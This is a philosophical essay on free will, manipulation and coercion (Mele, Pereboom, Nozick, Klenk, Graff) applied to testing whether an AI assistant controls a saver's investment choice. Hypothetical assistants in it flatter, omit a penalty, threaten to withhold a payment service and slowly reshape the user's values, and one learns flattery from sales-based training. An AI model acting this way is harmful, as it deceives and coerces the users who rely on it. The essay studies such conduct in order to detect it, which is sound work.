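Mele's zygote argument is harder to escape, because nobody ever interferes with the person's mind. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, and she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates the zygote. Thirty years later Ernie, the man it has become, does exactly what she planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him with Bernie, who is just like him and does the same thing,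 but who came into existence in the ordinary way. The argument runs:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible when he acts.
2. There is no relevant difference between how Ernie came to exist and how anyone comes to exist in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Ernie can have any history a compatibilist likes, as long as Diana foresaw it. He can learn from his mistakes, question his parents' values, and settle on his own after years of thought. Mele, who takes no side on whether compatibilism is true, concludes that compatibilists have to reject the first premise and accept that Ernie can be responsible. That conclusion seems acceptable, because Diana's plan adds nothing to Ernie's life that Bernie's lacks, and people who feel sure that Ernie is not responsible may be reacting to the thought of a goddess using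 him.

### Ann and Beth

Mele built another pair of cases to test whether an agent's history affects her freedom. Ann has acquired her values over a lifetime. Beth was nothing like Ann until last night, when manipulators brainwashed her in her sleep and made her almost a psychological duplicate. The next day both women do the same thing for the same reasons. Many people judge that Ann acts freely and Beth doesn't, and since the two now have nearly the same psychology, only their histories can explain the difference.

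Mele uses the pair to argue that compatibilists should care about history, not that they should give up compatibilism. On Frankfurt's theory, freedom depends only on how a person is at the moment of acting, so Beth is as free as Ann. This makes freedom a snapshot property like weight, because a person weighs seventy kilos however she came to weigh that much. On Mele's theory, freedom also depends on how the person came to be that way. This makes it a historical property like being sunburnt, because an identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn.

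If Mele is right, no examination of Beth's reasoning this morning could reveal what is wrong. She would give a reasonable interviewer the same answers Ann would, and the interviewer would find them sane and consistent.

### The hard-line reply

Philosophers call a reply "hard-line" if it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible, and "soft-line" if it finds a relevant difference between her and an ordinary person. McKenna's hard-line reply to Pereboom runs the four cases backwards, starting with Case 4. Someone undecided about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, so she should leave the matter open. If, as Pereboom says, neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should also leave it open in Case 3, then Case 2, and finally Case 1.

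McKenna supports this by pointing out that some new parents and religious converts report changing drastically without foreseeing or controlling the change, and we still treat them as responsible. He also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices and become unreliable in situations as remote as Plum's. This is a good reply, but even if it succeeds, it leaves open whether Plum is responsible in Case 1. McKenna's view of people like Beth is more informative. He thinks they are as responsible as anyone else for what they do after the manipulation, but responsible for fewer things, because an ordinary person can also be responsible for the character she acts from.

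### The soft-line reply and the ownership condition

Fischer and Ravizza's reply to cases like Beth's rests on the second half of guidance control, the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. They hold that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, normally as she grows up. This involves three things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- She sees that her choices make a difference to the world.
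- She accepts that other people can fairly resent, blame or praise her for what she does.
- She came to these beliefs in an appropriate way, and not through deception or brainwashing.

Beth has taken responsibility for her old way of reasoning but not for the one she acquired overnight. She therefore lacks guidance control, even though her reasoning works properly. Fischer and Ravizza can say that this distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose way of reasoning developed gradually.

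The obvious objection is that a manipulator could also implant the sense of ownership. Pereboom says he can adjust his first three cases to include it. The scientists in Case 2, for example, could program Plum to notice as a boy that his choices affect others, and to conclude that others may blame him for those choices. The third requirement is meant to exclude such manipulation, but each step in this programmed childhood could look just like a step in a normal one. If the steps are inappropriate only because someone planned them, Fischer and Ravizza need to explain why unplanned causes are acceptable when Plum has no more control over them.

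Critics also complain that a person could escape responsibility by never adopting the right view of herself. We often blame people partly for failing to see themselves as a source of harm. Fischer and Ravizza defend this part of their theory, but it makes ownership as awkward to test as Frankfurt's endorsement. In the slow-change version of her conversation, Maya would readily accept the blame if the investment went wrong.

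### Conditions on how values were acquired

Mele's condition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the person sees herself. It is negative because it describes a history that removes autonomy, rather than one that autonomy requires. A person fails it if she has values that she cannot shed and that she acquired in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess them. Beth fails because the manipulators changed her values while she slept, but Ann passes because she had the chance to examine hers and keep or drop them.

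Other philosophers draw the line differently. Haji asks whether an upbringing develops a child's ability to evaluate her values and act against them. On his view, a child whose parents beat her into being sweet does not have values of her own. John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to that process at the time. His question suits Maya's case well, because someone could show her the months of conversation and ask whether she would have resisted. Her answer would still need careful interpretation, since she would be judging the process with the values it gave her.

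Manipulation for a good end fails these conditions too. In one of Mele's cases, manipulators turn Chuck, who enjoys killing, into a kind man overnight, and he then does charitable things he would once have found unthinkable. Some philosophers think he deserves praise for them, but De Marco and Cyr expect many people to say he deserves no credit. An assistant that made Maya more prudent by bypassing her judgement would also have reduced her part in the choice, even if she ended up with more money.

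Soft-line replies all face the worry that, for any condition a compatibilist proposes, an opponent can design a victim who meets it. Ernie meets Mele's own condition because he had no capacities to bypass before Diana made the zygote. On other soft-line replies, the victim isn't responsible because a manipulator was involved. That explanation is hard to apply to Natalie, a gentle woman who wakes up murderous after a freak electromagnetic storm rewires her. No one manipulated her, yet she seems no more responsible than Beth.

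This worry is less serious for someone testing AI systems than for a compatibilist. A compatibilist wants to state what responsibility requires in every possible world, so a single case of a manipulated person who meets the proposed conditions but isn't responsible is enough to refute them. A tester needs a condition that identifies the kinds of manipulation that actually occur, and no assistant has Diana's foresight. Asking whether an influence worked through a person's judgement or bypassed it would be informative even if the test never gave the right answer about Ernie.

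### Why do people excuse manipulated agents?

The first premise of every manipulation argument relies on intuition, so psychologists and philosophers have tried to find out what causes that intuition. Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman he hates and afterwards endorses what he did. In one version, a scientist called Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly planned his upbringing so that he would commit the murder. In the other, a different family adopted Bill at the last minute and he came to hate the woman by chance. Of those who read the second version, 91% agreed that Bill killed of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr Z had raised him.

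Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on corrupted information, such as lies about the woman or ignorance of right and wrong, and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down". Answers to these questions accounted statistically for 82% of the manipulation's effect on judgements of his freedom. In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph explaining that Bill had learnt about morality, knew the truth about his victim and was not in the grip of an irresistible impulse. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will. Since this version of Bill closely resembles someone who passes a test of reasons-responsiveness, the result makes it harder to treat the first premise as obvious. But the figure is still 25 percentage points lower than when Bill was not manipulated.

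Sripada concludes that people excuse manipulated agents because they assume that manipulation damages the capacities compatibilists care about. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, reports new data that conflict with this. He finds that people doubt that the killing reflects the real Bill, the manipulated agent, largely because they think outside factors ultimately explain it. Most of manipulation's excusing effect, he finds, does not depend on worries about Bill's deep self. The disagreement is hard to settle with this kind of evidence. Sripada's participants answered all the questions after reading the story, in random order, so the pattern of their answers can't show which judgement led to which.

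Experiments that change one feature of the manipulation at a time are more informative. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven, each with 480 participants. In one story, a businessman at a café deliberately knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In one version, a tourist who plans to murder Cedric has put a drug in the businessman's coffee that makes him want to kill. In the other, a pigeon has dropped a nut in the coffee and splashed him. Across the six stories in the first experiment, participants rated the killer's responsibility at 5.74 out of 7 when an animal or object had set him off, and 3.52 when a manipulator had.

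Later experiments looked for the feature responsible. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, whether that person acted intentionally, or whether he foresaw how the killer would react. The largest drop came from bypassing, where the manipulator implants the desire to kill instead of working through the killer's own thinking. When the manipulator intended the death but only altered the killer's surroundings, the killer scored 5.42, compared with 3.63 when the manipulator bypassed his mind. This distinction is close to Mele's and suggests that his condition reflects how people ordinarily think. The same article describes a study in which Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people's judgements of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all of them. Most people apparently don't share Pereboom's view that the differences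 are irrelevant, though that alone doesn't prove him wrong.

A manipulator's intentions can also affect how much people blame the person manipulated, even when that person's situation stays the same. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told participants about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores, after which hungry workers raid a village and kill people. Some participants read that the government did this on purpose to provoke the raid, and others read that it was an accident. The workers knew nothing of the government's plans in either version. Among 78 participants, average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it had not. In another study, with 334 participants, the government always planned a raid, but the workers attacked either the village it had in mind or a different one. Participants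 blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89 versus 4.27).

Phillips and Shaw found that the effect was explained by participants' belief that the government had *made* the workers attack, not by their ratings of the government's wrongdoing. This suggests that participants had not simply moved some of the blame from the workers to the government. Participants also did not think that the situation itself had pushed the workers harder.

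The result is a reason for caution about calibrating a test of control against ordinary judgements of blame. The workers were equally hungry and had the same options in both versions. If they had less control in one, the difference did not come from their circumstances or their reasoning. A saver who loses her deposit because a badly designed assistant accidentally misleads her needs as much protection as one whom a company deliberately misled, even if onlookers would excuse the second saver more readily.

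### What a test at one moment misses

None of this settles whether determinism excludes responsibility, and a test of AI influence can leave that question open. The manipulation cases may be troubling for reasons other than determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case from Mele about Paru, a gentle woman whom manipulators turn into a would-be killer overnight. Her world is not deterministic, and until the last moment she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills one of the twins, and many people would still say she is not responsible, though nothing determined her choice. Manipulation therefore seems to raise a separate problem, which would remain whether or not determinism excludes responsibility.

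A person whose values were engineered by someone else can therefore pass a test applied at one moment. Suppose another saver, Priya, has wanted to be rich since her teens and has never cared about owning a home. Maya now wants the same, after months of conversation with her assistant. Both buy the fund when the fee is 2% and refuse when it is 6%. Neither minds the three-year penalty, because neither plans to buy a flat, and both say so when asked. Any change a tester made to the offer that evening would affect their decisions equally, so they would get the same score.

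Comparing Maya's choice with what she would have done without the assistant that evening doesn't help. Given only the fund's brochure, she would still buy, because she would read it with her new values. The comparison has to start before her values began to change. A tester could use a record of what she wanted a year ago, or follow similar savers who spent those months without the assistant or with one that had different instructions. Such gradual change is hard enough to detect that it needs its own methods.

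Even a good record would show only that Maya's values had changed. People change their minds about homes and money for good reasons, and new parents often change more in a month than Maya did in a year. If the assistant had pointed out that she moves city every two years and would lose money on a flat, and she had thought it over and agreed, her own judgement would have changed her values. The tester has to look at how the change happened, including whether she had the facts and the opportunity to disagree. This is harder than checking whether she responds to fees, and the tester will often have to do it from transcripts.

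### Responsible and wronged

Like Othello, a person can be responsible for an act and still have a complaint about the influence that led to it. Watson made a related point in an essay about Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Harris had suffered abuse and cruelty throughout his childhood, then spent years in detention centres and prisons. Watson did not suggest that this had left Harris incapable of responsible action, but he observed that knowing the history makes us ambivalent about blaming him. People can believe both that Harris is answerable for the murders and that others had treated him terribly.

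Fischer separates the two judgements more sharply. He grants that Plum is responsible in Pereboom's first three cases but denies that he is blameworthy. He has also argued that our intuitions about manipulated people track their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. If he is right, the manipulation cases are weak evidence against his theory of responsibility but strong evidence against using that theory unchanged to protect people. Sripada's first study is consistent with this view. Only a minority of those who read about Dr Z's scheme thought Bill had acted freely, yet Björnsson notes that the readers' average rating still leaned towards holding him morally responsible.

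This is another reason to set different thresholds for blame and protection. Excusing people too easily is unfair to those they harm, so an excuse should require evidence of serious damage to a person's ability to see or act on reasons. A regulator could restrict an assistant that tends to change people's values by bypassing their judgement, even without such damage.

Who is doing the blaming also matters. The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic universe knowing that it will lead a man to commit murder. Todd finds it even harder to accept that this God could blame the man than that the man is blameworthy. He takes this as evidence against compatibilism, while his critics reply that God can't blame the man because God himself was involved. By the critics' reasoning, even if Maya's sister can fairly blame her, the company whose assistant had spent months changing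 what Maya wanted would be in a poor position to answer her complaint by saying that the choice was hers.

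## Does the test tell persuasion, manipulation and coercion apart?

A robber points a gun at a shop clerk and demands the money in the till. She hands it over. Her reasoning is sound. She would have refused if the gun had plainly been a toy, and she would have run if the door behind her had been open. She would score high on any measure of reasons-responsiveness, yet the robber has taken away much of her control over what she does. Low responsiveness therefore can't explain what is wrong with coercion.

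The robber relies on the clerk's good sense. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, points out that a credible threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply, so coercers care a great deal about finding good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If Raz is right, studying how Maya reaches her decision could reveal manipulation, but a tester would have to examine her options to find coercion.

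A threat also differs from an argument in where the reason comes from. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) accept that threats and bribes give reasons in one sense, but they don't count them as rational persuasion, because the influencer creates the practical reason instead of pointing it out. An assistant that warns Maya about the three-year penalty is reporting a reason that would exist anyway, whereas one that will stop paying her rent unless she buys the fund has created the reason.

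### Threats, offers and baselines

Creating a reason is often harmless, since an employer who offers wages does it too. So a theory of coercion has to separate threats from offers. Robert Nozick tried to do this in his 1969 essay "Coercion", starting from five conditions that he adapted from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Applied to Maya, a company coerces her into moving her savings if:

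1. it threatens some consequence if she leaves them where they are;
2. the threat makes leaving them there much less attractive;
3. it makes the threat in order to get her to move them, and means her to recognise it as a threat;
4. she moves them;
5. the threat is part of her reason for doing so.

The first condition depends on what a threat is. For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she would have been in the normal and expected course of events, which he calls the baseline. An offer would make her better off than the baseline if she accepted it. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the sale of a first edition of *On Liberty* to show why such theories need a baseline. The book's owner can ask a very high price from someone whose life will feel incomplete without it. The buyer may feel she has to pay,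 but if she refuses, she is no worse off than before.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat can depend on which meaning is used. In one of Nozick's cases, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick suggests using whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer, which makes it a threat.

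The same difficulty can arise for Maya. If she has a contract for the payment service, telling her she will lose it unless she buys the fund is plainly a threat. But if she is on a free trial that ends on Friday, and the company will extend it for anyone who buys the fund, this is an ordinary sales offer. Her conversation with the assistant might be almost word for word the same in both cases, so a tester who had only the transcript could not tell whether it was a threat or an offer.

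Nozick adds an idea that is easier to use. A rational person would normally be willing to receive an offer, but would not normally choose to be threatened. A tester could ask savers whether they would want the company to make this proposal at all. Most would welcome a longer free trial, but hardly any would want their rent payments to depend on their investments.

### Frankfurt's narrower view

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1973 that a threat coerces only if the victim cannot resist her desire to avoid the penalty. On his view, someone who could have defied a threat but judged it wiser to comply has not been coerced, though she has acted reasonably and may deserve no blame. He also thought that an irresistible offer can leave a person's autonomy intact, provided she is content to act on the desire it arouses.

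A test of reasons-responsiveness would detect coercion in this narrow sense quite well. A clerk so panicked that she would hand over the money even if a police officer were coming through the door has lost her reactivity to reasons, and a tester could discover that by varying the circumstances. The test misses the calm clerk, but Frankfurt would say that nobody has coerced her.

That may be acceptable in a theory of responsibility, but it would protect Maya badly. She might work out that changing to another payment service takes three weeks, that she could lose her tenancy if she misses a rent payment, and that buying the fund would do her less harm. She could have defied the threat, so on Frankfurt's view she was not coerced, and the company could cite her careful reasoning in its defence. A test meant to protect people needs something closer to Nozick's broader account.

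### Options, and who restricted them

The test therefore also needs to require that Maya have at least one acceptable alternative to what the assistant is pushing her to do. One possible standard comes from the philosophers Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to refuse. By this standard, Maya probably has no acceptable alternative if refusing means losing the means to pay the rent, but she does if it means losing only a $5 monthly discount.

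The condition must also cover who restricted her options. Suppose Maya's bank is closing all its savings accounts, and an honest assistant tells her that the fund is the only product that will take her money this week. She has no good alternative, but the assistant didn't cause that, and it helped her by telling her. A tester wants to know what the assistant did, so the source of the pressure matters. This is compatible with Frankfurt's view, which may be right, that how free a choice is doesn't depend on whether another person or circumstances produced the pressure.

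The tester can apply both parts of the condition without knowing what the assistant intends. She has to find out what Maya could do before and after the conversation, and whether the assistant or its company controlled the difference. But if the assistant is bluffing about its power over the payment service, Maya may give in even though all her real options remain open. The tester therefore has to consider both Maya's real options and those the assistant has led her to believe she has.

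### What makes influence manipulative?

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or undermine her confidence in her own judgement so that she relies on his. These tactics are milder than the overnight brainwashing imagined in arguments about free will. People would still call all of them manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

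On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, but it wrongly excludes Irving's case, because Tonya does think about what he says. If "bypassing" covers any influence that isn't rational, the account is too broad, because dressing well for an interview would count as manipulation. Later versions hold that manipulation uses a person's reasoning and damages it. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. His account is the closest of these to a test of reasons-responsiveness, and it shares with that test the difficulty that someone has to say which reasons count.

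Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's states of mind fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Noggle uses the ideals that the manipulator himself accepts, so a tester would need to know which ideals an AI system accepts. Others hold that the influenced person's state of mind must actually be faulty, which a tester can check without knowing anything about the influencer's mind.

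Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and sulking, which need not mislead anyone. To include these cases, other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so.

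In 2025 Noggle tried to unify trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets a person to act against her better judgement. This fits the two parts of reasons-responsiveness, because trickery would damage a person's receptivity and pressure would damage her reactivity. But it is doubtful that all pressure works this way. The patient may be right that a good relationship with her doctor is worth more to her than avoiding an unnecessary pill. In that case the doctor, like the robber but on a smaller scale, has attached a penalty to refusal, and the tester should look at the patient's options instead of her reasoning.

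Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition is popular in discussions of technology, where much of the influence is hard to see. But it doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss, and Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes quite open. Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment gives this objection practical support, since labelling the sponsored books and warning readers did not significantly reduce the persuasion.

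Klenk himself thinks manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons. If a persuader found that her method revealed no reasons, she would choose a different one, whereas a manipulator would carry on. This account covers trickery, pressure, and a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level because children take whatever is there. Klenk suggests that researchers could examine such conditionals with causal models, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to measure manipulation.

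However, an assistant can be manipulative on Klenk's account even when Maya keeps control of her decision. For example, it might give her balanced evidence and never use its instruction to flatter her if she leans against buying. She makes up her own mind, but the assistant is still manipulative on this account because it would have used whatever worked.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes we can leave the definition open, identify the feature of an influence that bothers us, and ask whether that feature is a problem. This is sensible advice for a tester, who needs to know how the assistant affected Maya's choice but doesn't have to decide whether that counts as manipulation.

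### The politician who quotes Scripture

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation doesn't always damage a person's reasoning. If he is right, even a good test of reasoning could miss some manipulation. His first example is Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at his rallies so that these voters will think he is like them. He manipulates those who vote for him on this basis, yet he relies on their capacity to reason, because they have to infer from his quotations that he shares their values and then conclude that they should support him.

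Jones's voters are in the same position as Maya when her assistant never mentions the penalty. Many would have abandoned him if a newspaper had revealed his real opinions, so they can respond to that reason. But he would quote the same verses whether he was devout or a sceptic, and they would vote for him either way. The test can therefore handle Jones's case if the tester varies the truth about him, not just the information that reaches the voters.

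Another of Gorin's cases calls for a different kind of change. Dr Rasmussin does not want to give an expensive treatment to Ms Jackson, a very ill ninety-year-old patient who insists on it. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it. Instead he tells her, equally truthfully, that 10% die, and she decides it is too risky. Changing the survival rate would show only that Ms Jackson cares about survival. To find the problem, the tester has to keep the rate fixed and change the wording, because a difference in wording that carries no information shouldn't change the decision.

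In Gorin's hardest case for a tester, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, hiding no facts about the choices themselves, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to act on everything he told you. Varying the facts would not expose him, because each piece of advice would have changed with them.

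The test misses this manipulation, which seems right for the choices you made in those two months, because you controlled them however bad his motives were. The danger lies in the trust he built up. An assistant that is accurate about train times and recipes for a year, and then biased about one investment, could do more damage than one that had been unreliable from the start. Testing its ordinary advice would not reveal the bias, so the tester has to examine conversations in which the company stands to gain, with users who already trust the assistant.

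### Misleading with true statements

Selecting true facts is an especially easy way to manipulate someone while appearing to reason with her. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses a case in which the speaker has respectable motives. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion and sincerely believes her view is correct. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it wrongs Bob, who has not agreed to let Anna decide which evidence he sees. Her omission also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it would stop working if Bob understood what she was doing.

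Breakey limits the charge of rational manipulation in two ways that matter for AI assistants. Putting the most important points first is not manipulation, because nobody has time to mention everything. A one-sided case is also not rational manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect one, as jurors do from a lawyer and customers do from a salesman. Maya would look for the catch if a fund salesman praised the fund, but she is less likely to do so if the praise comes from the assistant that plans her meals and checks her spelling, because she thinks of the assistant as working for her.

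Mitchell and Douglas reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They set a strict standard for rational persuasion, then show that people can meet it and still act wrongly. On their account, a speaker rationally persuades a listener if the speaker gets her to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons for it, she adopts it because she recognises those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. They exclude subliminal messages and even indirect hints so that nobody can object that their examples aren't rational persuasion.

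In one example, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed but wants him to think it is open. She tells him that the shop normally opens at this time and that the sign in the window lists the current hour among its opening times. She also reminds him that he has talked to several customers today and none mentioned a closure. All of this is true and would normally be good evidence that the shop is open. Another example, from Claudia Mills, is a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to gay voters, and hides from each audience the policies that would lose its votes. They note that online platforms can reach vast numbers of people and choose very precisely who sees each message.

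In both examples, the listeners reason well from what they hear, as Gorin's voters do. Daphne's statements would have led Charles to the same belief whether the shop was open or closed, so his belief doesn't respond to the fact he asked about. The one-sided version of Maya's conversation works the same way, as we can see by varying the penalty itself.

The tester must still decide which omissions matter, or every short answer will fail. The obvious approach is to compare what Maya learns with what she would have learnt without the assistant. If the penalty is on the first page of a brochure she would have read, an assistant that persuades her to skip it has made her choice less responsive to the penalty. If the penalty appears only in a legal annex that nobody reads, the assistant has missed a chance to help but left her no worse informed. The tester can't determine by measuring responsiveness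 whether an assistant has a duty to give that help.

Mitchell and Douglas also describe a wrong that has little to do with facts. Alice barely knows Bertha, who has just learnt that she is pregnant and hasn't decided what to do. Alice immediately gives her excellent arguments for one choice. Alice may be acting wrongly because it isn't her place to persuade Bertha, and because she gives Bertha no time to think for herself first. Bertha might score well on any test of how she weighs the arguments, but she might have decided differently after a week alone with the question. A tester could look for that effect by comparing people who get advice immediately with people who get it after having time to think.

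### When good arguments are hard to resist

An influence doesn't take away control just because it is hard to resist, since good reasons can be hard to resist too. Discussions of influence often hold that there is a reason against using any influence that isn't "easily resistible", which usually means that resisting it takes little effort. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’*, a paper forthcoming in *Analysis*, objects that standard cases of rational persuasion fail this condition. Someone who has followed a clear proof can't easily go on doubting its conclusion. If a friend shows Maya a letter from the regulator saying that the fund is a fraud, she will find it very hard to go on wanting to invest.

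The objection is convincing, and it shows that a tester should measure control by whether the force of the influence depends on the merits of the choice, not by how strongly people feel moved or how many of them give in. The letter would no longer sway Maya if it turned out to be about a different fund, whereas flattery works as well for a bad fund as for a good one.

Even so, flattery can leave a person's sensitivity to the merits intact. Suppose that after a neutral conversation, 40 out of 100 savers like Maya would buy the fund at a 2% fee, and 10 would buy it at a 6% fee. After a flattering conversation, 70 would buy at 2% and 40 at 6%. The higher fee puts off 30 savers in each case, so by this measure flattery hasn't made them any less responsive to fees. But it has led 30 more savers to buy at each fee, even though a compliment gives them no reason to buy the fund.

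A tester who varies only the fee would find nothing wrong with the flattering assistant. She also has to vary something that isn't a reason, as with the wording of Ms Jackson's survival rate, and see whether the choice changes. To do this she must judge what counts as a reason, which is easy for compliments but harder for emotional appeals. Vivid photographs of diseased lungs, for example, may help a smoker give a risk the importance it deserves, and few people would call them manipulative.

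### From the influencer's intention to the influence

People dispute whether AI systems have intentions. If manipulation requires an intention, looking for it in the company behind the system doesn't help much, as Graff (2025) explains in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, writing about social media algorithms. People also dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of the people in it, and each of those people may truthfully deny having intended the result.

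If manipulation required no intention at all, almost anyone would count as a manipulator. Graff imagines Alice, who has spent an evening looking at photographs of her friends at parties and feels dissatisfied with her own life. Her friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert, and she says yes because of her mood. Brandon influenced her when she wasn't thinking well, but he didn't know that and didn't manipulate her.

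Pepp and colleagues deal with such cases by looking at why the influence occurs. In their summary for Cardiff University, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they keep the idea that manipulation tends to bypass rational decision-making but drop the requirement of an intention. Instead, according to a passage Graff quotes from their 2022 paper, a behaviour that influences someone is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, so it isn't manipulation. But suppose a social media site shows Alice the party photographs followed by an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learnt that this sequence makes people like her click. The sequence's effect then helps explain why the site shows it, so the condition is met. Klenk makes a related point about subscriptions that are hard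 to cancel in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*. The design's function is to keep customers locked in, so the effect is not accidental even if nobody intended it.

This condition can cover an assistant trained on sales figures. If the assistant flatters savers because flattery raised sales during training, it meets the condition even if nobody at the company ever thought of flattering them. Graff thinks the condition is a step in the right direction, but he objects that it is often impossible to explain what a complex learning system does. A developer could partly answer this objection by training one version of the assistant to maximise sales and another without that incentive, then comparing them, but outsiders usually can't do that. A more serious limit on the condition's use in protecting people is that an assistant might leave out the penalty because of a programming mistake.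 The effect on sales wouldn't explain that omission, yet Maya would be just as badly placed.

Graff proposes to ask about risk instead. He argues that influencing people online is wrong if it predictably risks undermining their autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to asbestos, where we can know that an employer exposed a worker to unacceptable danger without knowing whether it gave him cancer. Critics have objected that people often decide badly even without the influence of algorithms, so there may be little autonomy to undermine. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the influence need only be likely to leave people with substantially less of it than they would otherwise have had.

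Graff then sets two conditions for autonomy. A person must be able to act for normative reasons often enough, and her decisions must cohere with her wider commitments and plans. The second is needed because people often have good reasons for several incompatible things. In one example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to a concert instead is not irrational, but if an algorithm targets her night after night when she feels insecure, she may have a good reason for each evening out and still never learn French. Graff says that such reasons are not really her own.

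An influence can undermine either condition by damaging a person's abilities or by putting her in circumstances where she can't use them well, so there are four possibilities.

| | Responding to reasons | Coherence with one's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to abilities | Weakens the ability to deliberate or to tell truth from falsehood | Weakens the ability to form projects and keep to them, for instance by lowering self-esteem |
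| Bad circumstances | Presents things that are not reasons as if they were, through falsehoods or misleading framing | Creates a strong temptation to act on reasons that don't fit one's projects, for instance by exploiting a passing mood |

Graff admits that the boundaries between the four are somewhat artificial and that he provides no "clear-cut criteria" for recognising cases. He offers warning signs that should lead to further investigation. His table is a useful list of what a test should look for, but it gives no threshold for how much loss is too much and no way to measure it. His examples are mostly illustrations, and he leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

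### Maya's five conversations

The table below applies the test to the five versions of Maya's conversation, assuming that the tester can change the fund itself and leave the assistant free to respond.

| Version | What happens if the fund gets worse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | The assistant reports the change and Maya stays out | Passes, as it should |
| One-sided truth | The assistant doesn't mention the larger penalty and she buys | Fails, as it should |
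| Pressure | She may ignore the higher fee, or react to it normally while being readier to buy at any fee | May pass wrongly, unless the tester also removes the flattery |
| Threat | She may still buy, because losing the payment service would cost her more | Unclear, until the tester examines her options |
| Slow change | She reacts as sensibly as a saver who has always wanted to be rich | Passes wrongly |

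Even when the test seems to detect the threat, its result is misleading. If Maya buys at both 2% and 6%, a tester might conclude that she has stopped responding to fees. But she might also buy at both fees if her employer had promised to add $5,000 to the savings of anyone who chose the fund, and nobody would say that her employer had taken away her control. In each case she has noticed the fee and found something that outweighs it. The cases differ only in how they compare with the baseline, since the employer has added to her options and the assistant has made one of them much worse.

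Pressure can also involve a bit of each problem. "Clever people are signing up tonight" flatters Maya, but it also suggests that the offer will end soon. If that is false, it is trickery, and the tester can treat the deadline as one more fact to vary. If the company really will withdraw the offer at midnight, the deadline is a reason to decide quickly, and the company created it. The tester should then ask whether the deadline leaves Maya enough time to read the brochure.

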